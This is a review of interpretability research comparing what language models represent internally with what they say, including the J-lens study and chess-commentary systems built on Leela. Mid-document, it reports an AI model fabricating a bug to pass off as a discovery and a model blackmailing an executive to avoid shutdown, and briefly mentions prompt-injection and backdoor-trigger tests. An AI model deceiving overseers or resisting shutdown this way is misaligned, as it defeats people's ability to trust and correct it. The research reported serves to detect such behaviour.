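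Feng and colleagues then studied three situations in which models answer wrongly. In the first, instructions planted in the text misled the model. In the second, training had taught the model to answer wrongly in response to a hidden trigger. The third involved stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. In all three, the facts read from the model's activations matched the text better than its answers did.

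These tests show that a model can represent the right answer and state the wrong one, but not how often this causes ordinary errors, since two of the tests deliberately provoked wrong answers. The text also stated the facts, so the models only had to link the right words. To know where a knight stands after 20 moves, however, a model has to work out a position that the text never states.

### A model that always answers yes

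In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli looked for the point at which models lose a right answer. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 candidates followed from the premises, and the other half were copies of these with one change of meaning. For example, one true conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module has been tested, and its false copy swaps the application and the module.

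Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half the questions. A linear probe on its activations separated true candidates from false ones with an AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90%. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe only on types of proof that were not in its training data.

As far as the probe can show, the model's internal state is right with probability $a = 0.9$. Its statement matches that state with probability $e = 0.5$, so half of its statements are true, the same share as for a model that guesses without representing anything about the proof.

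Not all of the 0.96 reflects logic, because some false conclusions sound implausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82. The best evidence comes from false conclusions that use the same words as the true ones but swap the roles of two things. On these, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The model's internal state therefore contains a judgement that depends on the premises, but the overall figure overstates its strength.

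### A misplaced threshold

The margin is the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO as its next token:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}.$$

If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0. The margin can rank the candidates well even if the model gives every candidate the same answer, as an example with four invented numbers shows.

| Candidate | Does it follow? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.9 |
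|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.8 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| D | No | 1.7 | YES | NO |

Both true candidates have higher margins than both false ones, so the AUC is 1. With the threshold at 0, the model still gets only two of the four right. Moving the threshold to 2.9 corrects both errors without changing any margin. If B's margin were 2.2, one of the four true–false pairs would be in the wrong order, so the AUC would be 0.75 and no threshold would get more than three answers right.

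Qwen3-0.6B's margins had an AUC of 0.89, but all 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 types of proof, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each type. The new thresholds raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. So most of what the probe found could be recovered from the model's output scores, without looking at its activations.

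Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same 81% without labelled examples, but this works only if half the candidates are known to be true. The right threshold also depends on the wording of the question. When Villuri and colleagues reused a threshold from a differently worded prompt, accuracy was between 63% and 83%.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero but changed the ranking of the candidates much less, so they seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins rather than by teaching the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than a better threshold could achieve, so the reasoning probably did more than shift the margins.

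Larger models in the same family did not have this problem.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers (% right) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of YES or NO (% right) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Margin with corrected threshold (% right) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

A model can also compute the right answer and then fail to state it for reasons unrelated to logic. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could answer freely because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO.

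The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. But judging from the totals, it was wrong on about 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would have raised accuracy only slightly.

Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. When the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the margins were from the threshold. Beyond about two standard deviations, the models did no better than chance.

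Arbitrary labels caused a different kind of error. When "B" meant that the conclusion follows and "A" that it doesn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin was almost always lower for true candidates than for false ones, so swapping the two labels would have helped, but moving the threshold could not. Villuri and colleagues call this a grounding failure. It is narrower than the failure that concerned Harnad, because the model only had to connect a letter to a meaning the prompt had just given it.

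### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and a probe together suggest why.

| Explanation | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Reads the answer | A better threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Reads the answer | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | A model that computes the answer |

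Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers were mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part. To check that the method can also return a null result, Villuri and colleagues built a second task. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must judge whether it ends at a given square. Each false answer was the true end point of another ant's path, so the square alone did not show whether an answer was true. A probe given only the square scored exactly 0.50.

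Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so both recovered almost no information about the right answer. For two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70.

The short paths are an exception to the conclusion that the output scores contain most of what a probe can read. On these paths, the margin was 0.09 above chance and the probe was 0.20 above, so the margin lacked more than half of the readable signal. How much of this signal is missing from a model's output scores may depend on the task as well as on the model.

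"Absent" is also a tentative label, because it means only that a linear probe found nothing. Linear probes found little trace of the board in Othello-GPT until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours".

### What the answer's text gives away

Many earlier studies let models write their answers freely and trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether the answers were right. Villuri and colleagues tried this with their logic problems and found that they could predict correctness without the activations. For the 4B model, a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize from the text alone.

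Bad labels can also create a false result. If a program marks an answer correct because it shares keywords with the official one, the label depends partly on the answer's wording. A probe that only reads the wording will then appear to detect whether the model knows the answer.

This is a good reason to compare every probe with the visible text, but Villuri and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies. A wrong capital city is still a complete answer, and it may look just like the right one. A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' gap either, because they also scored several candidate answers by output probability, and moving a threshold does not change which candidate scores higher.

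### Wrong steps, tools and moves

Other recent studies report similar gaps but do not all measure the same thing. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished altered problems from the originals with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer.

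These results are compatible. If the probe's signal is strong for every altered problem, it cannot distinguish which ones the model recovers from. The study also doesn't show that the models represented the right answer, since an internal state can register that something is wrong with a number without containing the correct one.

Goel and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The scores clustered at two values, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. But asking a model how confident it is differs from asking "Is there a mistake in an earlier step?", so the models may have been able to report more than they did.

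They then tried to use the probe to correct errors. The safest method was to generate several continuations and keep the one the probe rated least likely to be an error. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Telling the model to check its work, or regenerating the previous step, made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) examined what a request requires of an AI assistant, which may need to look something up, process information or change something in the outside world. A request to find this month's bills and pay the largest one involves all three. Probes on four open-weight models classified 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests correctly on all three counts. When the models classified the requests in words, they were correct for only 54% to 69%.

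However, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models received definitions and four examples. Simple classifiers that learned from the same labels but saw only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own answers scored 68%, the text classifiers up to 86% and the probe 94%, so about 18 of the 26 points between the model and its probe can be explained without the model's activations. On requests with misleading wording, the probes scored about 60% and the text classifiers under 40%, which is better evidence that the activations contain information that the text classifiers miss.

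In Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, the output was an action rather than an answer. The language model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. If $q$ is the decoded belief, $g$ the inferred value and $s_a$ the position after action $a$, the belief–action gap is

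$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s_a)].$$

The gap is zero if the model chose the best action according to its own estimated beliefs and values. It averaged 0.47 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to act at once, and 0.27 when the model reasoned first. After reasoning, the model's location was harder to read from its activations, so a more precise internal representation of its location doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

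The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted the model's moves poorly. With four moves to choose from, they correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after. A poor estimate of the model's values will make its actions look inconsistent even if they aren't, so part of the improvement may come from a better estimate.

The model's own reports give simpler evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. Okcu and colleagues also tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a best action to a worse one, all six of its reports about the current situation stayed correct. Wrong beliefs about the grid, at least those the model could report, don't explain these mistakes.

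When Okcu and colleagues added to the model's reasoning text a sentence claiming that its second choice was right, the model usually switched to that choice. It always switched if it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%. Pushing the model's activations towards a particular action worked in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. As with the edits to chess networks, this failure may reflect the chosen direction and layers more than what the model uses.

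### What a model is ready to say

All these probes test for something the researchers chose in advance. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which produces a list of words instead. For each word in the vocabulary of Anthropic's language model, Claude, the J-lens finds the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later.

The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, builds on an older method called the logit lens. A model uses a table of weights, $W_U$, to turn the activations in its top layer into token scores. The logit lens applies the same table to a lower layer. This works poorly in early layers, which may represent a concept along different directions than the top layer does.

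The J-lens corrects for this by measuring what later layers do with a small change. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ those in the top layer at the same token or a later one. The table of partial derivatives between them, called the Jacobian, gives the effect of a tiny change in each number in the lower layer on each number in the top layer. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts:

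$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

To read a layer, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of its activations, and list the highest-scoring tokens. In any one text, an activation might lead to a word for a reason peculiar to that text. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many texts, so the lens finds what the model is generally ready to say.

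When Claude Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 some layers later and 49 near the end. Neither 21 nor 42 appeared in the question or the answer.

### Swapping and suppressing concepts

A word on the list might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers exchanged one concept for another. Let $V$ contain the lens directions for two words. They calculated how strongly each word was present, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and swapped the two numbers:

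$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the strengths of "spider" and "ant" in its activations changed the answer to 6. For example, if "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the swap would make them 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activations the same.

Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the middle step to compute the answer, and that the swaps didn't work just because the direction for "spider" partly encodes "8".

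The researchers also represented each middle step by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split the result into two parts. The part that a few lens directions could reproduce made up only 10–15% of the variation. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers blocked the change from reaching the lens directions in later layers.

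To suppress concepts more broadly, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, because removing those would only have stopped it from speaking. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. It did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own text.

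### The same fact in two forms

In one of the swap experiments, a model stated the wrong answer while still using the right one. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

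*J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, interprets this to mean that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reports and flexible reasoning. The intervention disrupted only the second route.

A model can also use a fact that doesn't appear on the lens's list. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the list. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. When they changed the forties to sixties in its activations, it answered 65, but the same change didn't affect where it broke lines.

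A successful probe may find the representation of a fact that a model uses to continue a text, but not the one it uses to answer a question. A chess model might then play legal moves around a pawn on d4 but describe the position as if the square were empty. This could happen even if the model represents the pawn correctly and uses its internal board to choose moves.

The lens has also picked up signs that a model's statement does not match its own assessment. In one test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, inserted one and planned to present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared on the lens's list as the model wrote that it would add the bug, before its text mentioned deception. The researchers chose this single transcript as an example, so it can't show how often the lens would catch such cases or raise false alarms.

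In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The researchers conclude that recognising the test helped to prevent blackmail.

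*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, commissioned by the company, finds this experiment less convincing than the swaps. Suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, and what the model writes affects what it does next. The change in behaviour may therefore come partly from the missing text. According to the review, the suppression probably still has some direct effect, because the model did not attempt blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

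### Open models and limits

Outside researchers can apply the method to open-weight models. *JLence* rebuilds it from the published description for four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Its derivatives match direct numerical estimates to within about 1–2%. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the words on the list reflect what a model is computing.

The review reports a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B in which, for some examples, swapping the middle step worked about as well as swapping the answer. The same comparison was evidence for a separate middle step in Claude, but it is not evidence for one in those Qwen examples.

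A commenter on the review tried to use the lens to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B was following hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, and a classifier based only on which words appeared in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the lens may have added little to reading the transcript. Villuri and colleagues recommend the same comparison for probes.

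According to the original study, the lens captures a model's reportable concepts only approximately. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and the researchers could not make sense of some lists even in later layers. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a test that swapped countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer, and number swaps did especially badly. The model may not represent numbers along the directions for their tokens, or it may calculate with them in some other way.

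A word can appear on the list without the model making a claim. If "fake" is on the list, the model may have judged something to be fake, or the topic may have come up. When a model was told to ignore a concept, the concept appeared more often than when it wasn't mentioned, but less often than when the model was asked to think about it.

For chess, the most serious limit is that the list does not show how its words relate to each other. "Queen", "bishop" and "attack" could all be on it whether the queen attacks the bishop, the bishop attacks the queen or a pawn stands between them. Propositional probes can combine words into facts, but only the kinds of fact researchers have trained them to detect.

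## Can a language model be trained to report what a chess network knows?

Language models write fluently about chess but often get the positions of the pieces wrong. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton combined a language model with Leela, which chooses strong moves but produces no words, in a system called Queen. p.b. had proposed a similar combination in 2022. Queen receives a position, writes an analysis in English and recommends a move.

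The language model in Queen never receives the position as text. Its only information about the board comes from Leela's activations. If it can reliably report where the pieces are, it must be able to put at least part of Leela's internal state into words.

### Joining Leela to a language model

Queen's encoder is a Leela network with 15 layers and 240 million parameters. It uses the design in *Chessformer* (2026), and each layer represents each of the 64 squares with 1,024 numbers. Queen's language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters.

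Sixteen new layers connect the two by cross-attention. Here, each text token gathers information from the 64 squares instead of from earlier tokens. Let $d$ be the activations of a text token. The new layer computes a query $q$ from $d$, and a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$ from Leela's activations for each square $s$. In simplified form, it then computes

$$w_s = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{64} e^{q\cdot k_r}}, \qquad d' = d + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{64} w_s v_s.$$

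A square whose key matches the query gets a large weight $w_s$. When Queen writes about a bishop on b4, for example, it can draw mostly on b4 and the squares around it. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, so Leela's activations have no effect on the language model at first, and training gradually increases their influence.

The new layers sit before every second layer of the language model, up to the 31st. The first ones read Leela's early layers and the last ones read its late layers.

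### Questions about the board

Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the new layers on questions about the board, using a program to generate the questions and answers. They kept both original networks fixed, apart from adding new tokens for the 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. They added these tokens because ordinary words such as "bishop" and "knight" have meanings outside chess, and because SmolLM3 splits the names of squares inconsistently.

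The questions came in four stages. Each later stage mixed in some earlier questions so that the system did not forget how to answer them.

| Stage | Typical question | Correct on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97 |
| Moves and attacks now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97 |
| Pieces after one to eight moves | After the bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth row? | 99.97 |
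| Moves and attacks after one to eight moves | After the pawn goes from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07 |

These are good results for a small language model, but the first stage reveals little about what Leela computes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that 12 of Leela's 112 input grids already mark where each kind of piece stands. Queen can answer correctly as long as this information remains in Leela's activations.

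It is also unclear whether Leela's network computed which pieces attack d5, or whether the new layers and the language model computed this from the locations of the pieces. The new layers have 470 million parameters, nearly twice as many as Leela, so they can do a lot of computation themselves. Nonlinear probes have the same problem, and a comparison with an untrained Leela network would help here too.

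In the last two stages, Leela processes only the position before the given moves. The rest of the system has to update the board, which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often failed to do in long variations.

None of the questions is about Leela's top move, the reply it predicts or its estimate of who is winning. The question stages therefore train Queen to report the position, but not Leela's analysis of it.

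### Learning from its own analyses

To teach Queen to write whole analyses, Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 15,000 positions. They kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and lowered the player's winning chances by at most 10 percentage points. After training on these, Queen had a rating of 1782.

The model then improved by training on its own analyses. In each round, it analysed hundreds of thousands of positions, named up to three promising moves in each, and analysed the positions those moves led to. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merged the analyses of the resulting positions into one analysis of the original position, and the first model trained on that.

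A program, not Qwen, decides which move the merged analysis recommends. Let $v(p_m)$ be the model's evaluation of the position after move $m$, from the opponent's point of view. The value of the original position is then

$$V(p) = \max_m\,[-v(p_m)].$$

If three alternative moves lead to positions evaluated at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 for the opponent, the first move is best and is worth +2.25 to the player.

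In the Ruy Lopez line 3...a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.Nxe5, the model might at first overlook that 5...Qd4 wins back the pawn. Once the queen is on d4, the double attack is easier to find. The merged analysis can then include an explanation of it one move earlier, and training on that analysis should help the model find the double attack from that earlier position by itself. AlphaZero's training works similarly, except that its network learns moves and evaluations rather than text.

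Stockfish is used to correct this process at several points. If all three of the model's moves are bad, the program replaces the worst one with Stockfish's best move. If the model makes a mistake in one of the later positions, that position becomes the new starting point, so that the merged analyses use positions the model handles well. The program discards a merged analysis if its main line is worse than the model's original one. It also replaces the final numerical evaluation with Stockfish's.

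Over seven rounds, the rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating is based on 32 games against eight chess programs and has a standard error of roughly 80 points. The drop in the fifth round could be due to chance, and so could the 33-point difference between Queen and the median grandmaster. Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, is far too large to be due to chance.

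The improvement did not depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses. In another version, a program wrote the first analyses by filling in templates with features from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation, such as undefended pieces and mobility. This version rose from 2115 to 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for Queen at the same stage.

### What Leela contributes

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version without Leela. They gave it a list of all the pieces as text and trained it on the same questions and the same analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found an acceptable first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. A version with Leela but trained without the questions found one in 1.3%.

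Both versions are rated 514, but the calculation gives that rating to any model that loses all 32 games, so it doesn't measure how weak they are. The comparison was also made before the seven rounds of self-training, so it doesn't show whether either version could have caught up.

The version without Leela had all the facts about the position but still played badly, which suggests that Leela's activations provide more than the locations of the pieces. However, the two versions also received the board in different ways, and a small language model may make poor use of a long list.

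*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations better. Its system, LLAMIA, turns the activations from Leela's second-to-last layer into 32 extra tokens for a 14-billion-parameter language model. Unlike Queen, LLAMIA can try a move and run Leela again on the new position. It also receives Leela's preferred moves and evaluations as text.

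They trained several versions that differed only in what the language model received. The table shows how well each version ranked puzzles by difficulty and by how interesting people found them, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no better than chance. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for commentary on whole games.

| What the language model received | Difficulty | Interest | Commentary |
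|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from a chess network | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Activations from a general board encoder | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Leela's moves and evaluations as text | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| The same text and Leela's activations | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The model in the second row provides the comparison missing from the Queen study. It also received 32 extra tokens about the board, but they came from a network that doesn't choose moves, and it did much worse. When Harini and colleagues trained LLAMIA with 8 of its 32 tokens taken from other positions, its commentary score fell to 0.63. The benefit therefore depends on what Leela's activations contain about the position, not just on having extra tokens.

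Harini and colleagues call the gap between the last two rows "verbalization debt", because putting Leela's output into words loses information. But the text contained only a short list of moves with their probabilities and evaluations, and a longer description might have lost less.

Some of the results are also uncertain. The score for difficulty is 0.71 in one table of the study and 0.67 in another. GPT-4o assigned the commentary scores, which were also the reward in training, so the models may partly have learned to suit GPT-4o's scoring. This can't explain the whole gap, because before that stage of training the scores were already 0.58 with Leela's activations and 0.32 with text alone. Twelve skilled players also preferred the commentary based on activations in 72% of 180 judgements.

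It is less clear what information LLAMIA gets from the activations. A small network trained directly on them could not predict how interesting people found a puzzle, and its ranking of puzzles by difficulty scored only 0.15. LLAMIA's language model must therefore contribute much of the judgement, and its commentary may not report something Leela had already computed.

### Better moves than descriptions

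Bhaskar and colleagues compared Queen with other models on 1,000 tactical puzzles. They checked the first move and the whole line that each model predicted, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the analyses from 1 to 5 for their variations and for their use of concepts such as forks and pins.

| Model | Rating | First move without a mistake (%) | Whole line without a mistake (%) | Variations | Concepts |
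|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5 | 35.6 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | Lost every game | 43.2 | – | 2.48 | 2.16 |

Queen leads Gemini by nine points on the first move but by only two on the whole line. When Queen's first move was good, the rest of its line was free of mistakes 75% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini. This may be because Queen found the first move in harder puzzles or predicted longer lines. But it could also mean that Leela's activations help Queen more with choosing a move than with working out what follows.

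The scores for concepts show a larger discrepancy. Queen plays far better than GPT-5.6 Luna but describes positions slightly worse. Queen's average score is between 2 and 3. A 2 means that most of an analysis's claims about patterns in the position are false, and a 3 means that the analysis is generally correct but makes serious false claims about them.

One of Queen's sample analyses contains errors of this kind, using common chess phrases where they don't apply. It says Black's knight on f8 is still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. In a later variation, White's rook captures on f2. The analysis says Black then develops the bishop to d6 "with tempo against the white rook", but a bishop on d6 doesn't attack f2.

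Queen's training has no step that would remove such errors. Stockfish checks the moves and evaluations but not the prose, and Qwen is instructed not to add chess knowledge or repair mistakes when it merges analyses. If the model calls a good move a fork when it isn't one, the false description can survive the merging, and the model then trains on it again. Bhaskar and colleagues also suspect this is why the concept score stayed low.

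The exact scores are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, was one of the models being judged, and had written Queen's first training analyses. The judge received Stockfish's best lines but, unlike Hebbar and colleagues' judge, had no tools for checking attacks or pins. It was also instructed to ignore mistakes about whether a square is light or dark, because Queen sometimes processes the board in mirror image.

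### Passing on concepts or moves

Other systems give the language model much less of the chess program's internal state. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to read 21 concepts, such as king safety and space, from Leela's activations, with an average accuracy of 91%. For each move, GPT-4o received only the names of the few concepts that changed most, and nothing else from Leela's activations. It also received an engine's evaluation.

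Five strong amateur players then judged comments on 50 moves. The table shows their correctness ratings, from 0 to 1, and how often they found each type of error.

| | GPT-4o alone | With engine evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Illegal moves or missing pieces (%) | 46 | 28 | 20 |
| Tactical errors (%) | 46 | 40 | 26 |
| Errors about long-term advantages (%) | 28 | 26 | 28 |
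| Wrong evaluation (%) | 32 | 30 | 34 |

When GPT-4o was given the concepts, its comments were about as correct as those written by people, which scored 0.62. But errors about long-term advantages did not become rarer, even though many of the concepts concern them. GPT-4o still has to work out why a king is unsafe, because the label "king safety" doesn't include the reason. Simpler errors did become rarer, but this may have another cause, because Kim and colleagues also listed every attack on an enemy piece in the prompt to prevent them.

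C1-4B receives no data from inside a chess program. Tang and colleagues first trained it on Stockfish solutions that Gemini 3 Flash had put into words, then rewarded it only for correct first moves. After this training, it solved more puzzles than Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help.

With the reward, accuracy on the hardest puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the explanations for these puzzles may not capture why the solutions work. C1-4B was trained only on puzzles, which may be why it lost all its full games in the Queen study.

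### Do the reasons produce the move?

None of these results shows that the reasons a system gives are the ones that led to its move. In Kim and colleagues' system they can't be, because GPT-4o comments on a move that someone else has already chosen. At best, its comments could explain why Leela would play the move, but the concepts that change after a move need not be the reason for choosing it.

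C1-4B learned from deliberately unfaithful explanations, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote after Tang and colleagues told it to pretend that it didn't know the solution and was discovering it. In a test with 8,000 examples, this pretence raised the trained model's accuracy from 16.3% to 20.1%. C1-4B may still have learned to use such reasoning to find moves, but the reward would be the same if it chose the move first and made up the reasoning afterwards.

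Queen's training analyses are closer to a record of how the program chose a move, because they come from analyses of the positions after each candidate move. But the program chooses by comparing numbers, and Qwen has to support the chosen move even if the written analyses favour another. After training, Queen also writes about these comparisons without running the search that produced them.

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that Queen copies Leela's move and then invents a reason for it, so they tested Queen on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal strength. Queen chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them. This rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy would also often choose a different move when several are almost equally good. Even if Queen chooses its own move, it could still invent the reason afterwards.

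The order of the text is another reason for doubt. In the sample analysis, Queen describes the position in general terms, names the best move, and only then compares it with the alternatives. Since it writes one token at a time, the written comparison cannot have influenced the move it had already named. Queen may have made a similar comparison in its activations, but the text doesn't show whether it did.

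Researchers could make Queen write its reasons before it names a move, and then replace those reasons with bad ones that don't mention any move. If Queen still chose the same move, the written reasons probably had little influence. Chen and colleagues ran similar experiments with four-in-a-row, but their paragraphs also named the move, a problem this test would avoid.

Another test would change the position so that a stated reason no longer applies. Suppose Queen recommends 5...Qd4 in the Ruy Lopez line and gives the reason that the queen wins back a pawn by attacking both the knight on e5 and the pawn on e4. With White's d-pawn on d3 instead of d2, the pawn on e4 is defended and the double attack no longer wins back a pawn. If Queen recommended 5...Qd4 just as often and gave the same reason, the reason would be false and probably hadn't led to the recommendation.

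Researchers could also edit Leela's activations, as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT. Queen's language model gets information about the board only from these activations, so it could not detect the edit by checking the original position. If erasing the pawn on e4 from the activations changed both the move and the explanation to fit the new board, both would depend on the same internal board. The explanation still might not reflect how the move was chosen, since Leela's activations could influence the move and the words separately.

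Cui and colleagues' method could test whether Queen's analyses help other players find good moves, but helpful analyses need not be faithful.

Queen allows a simpler test for false statements about the board, because it has learned to answer direct questions. When it falsely writes that a bishop on d6 attacks a rook on f2, researchers could ask it which pieces attack f2. If it answered correctly, the language model would have the information, and the error would lie in how Queen writes its analyses. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because Queen may have become worse at answering questions while it learned to write analyses.

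## What has been found for language about the everyday world?

A program can check Queen's answer about which pieces attack f2 because chess has complete rules, a full record of every position, and engines that settle most disputes about who is winning. Everyday settings such as kitchens lack all three. Researchers who study language about them need another way to check a model's statements, and their choice limits what the results can show.

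### Colours

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared a language model's activations for colour words with how people see the colours. It used CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In an earlier survey, 51 people had each named 330 colour samples, and each colour word's location was the average of the samples given that name. For each pair of 18 common colour words, the researchers measured how alike the colours look and how alike the model's activations for the words are, then checked whether the two measures ranked the pairs in a similar order.

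When colour words appeared in identical sentences, the best layer of BERT, an early language model, had a rank correlation of 0.24 with human perception. This means it would agree with people about which of two pairs of colours looks more alike roughly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But fastText, which assigns each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, scored 0.23. The language models had a slightly larger lead when a linear probe predicted the colour coordinates. Ordinary text evidently contains some information about how colours look, but these models extracted little more of it than simple word statistics do.

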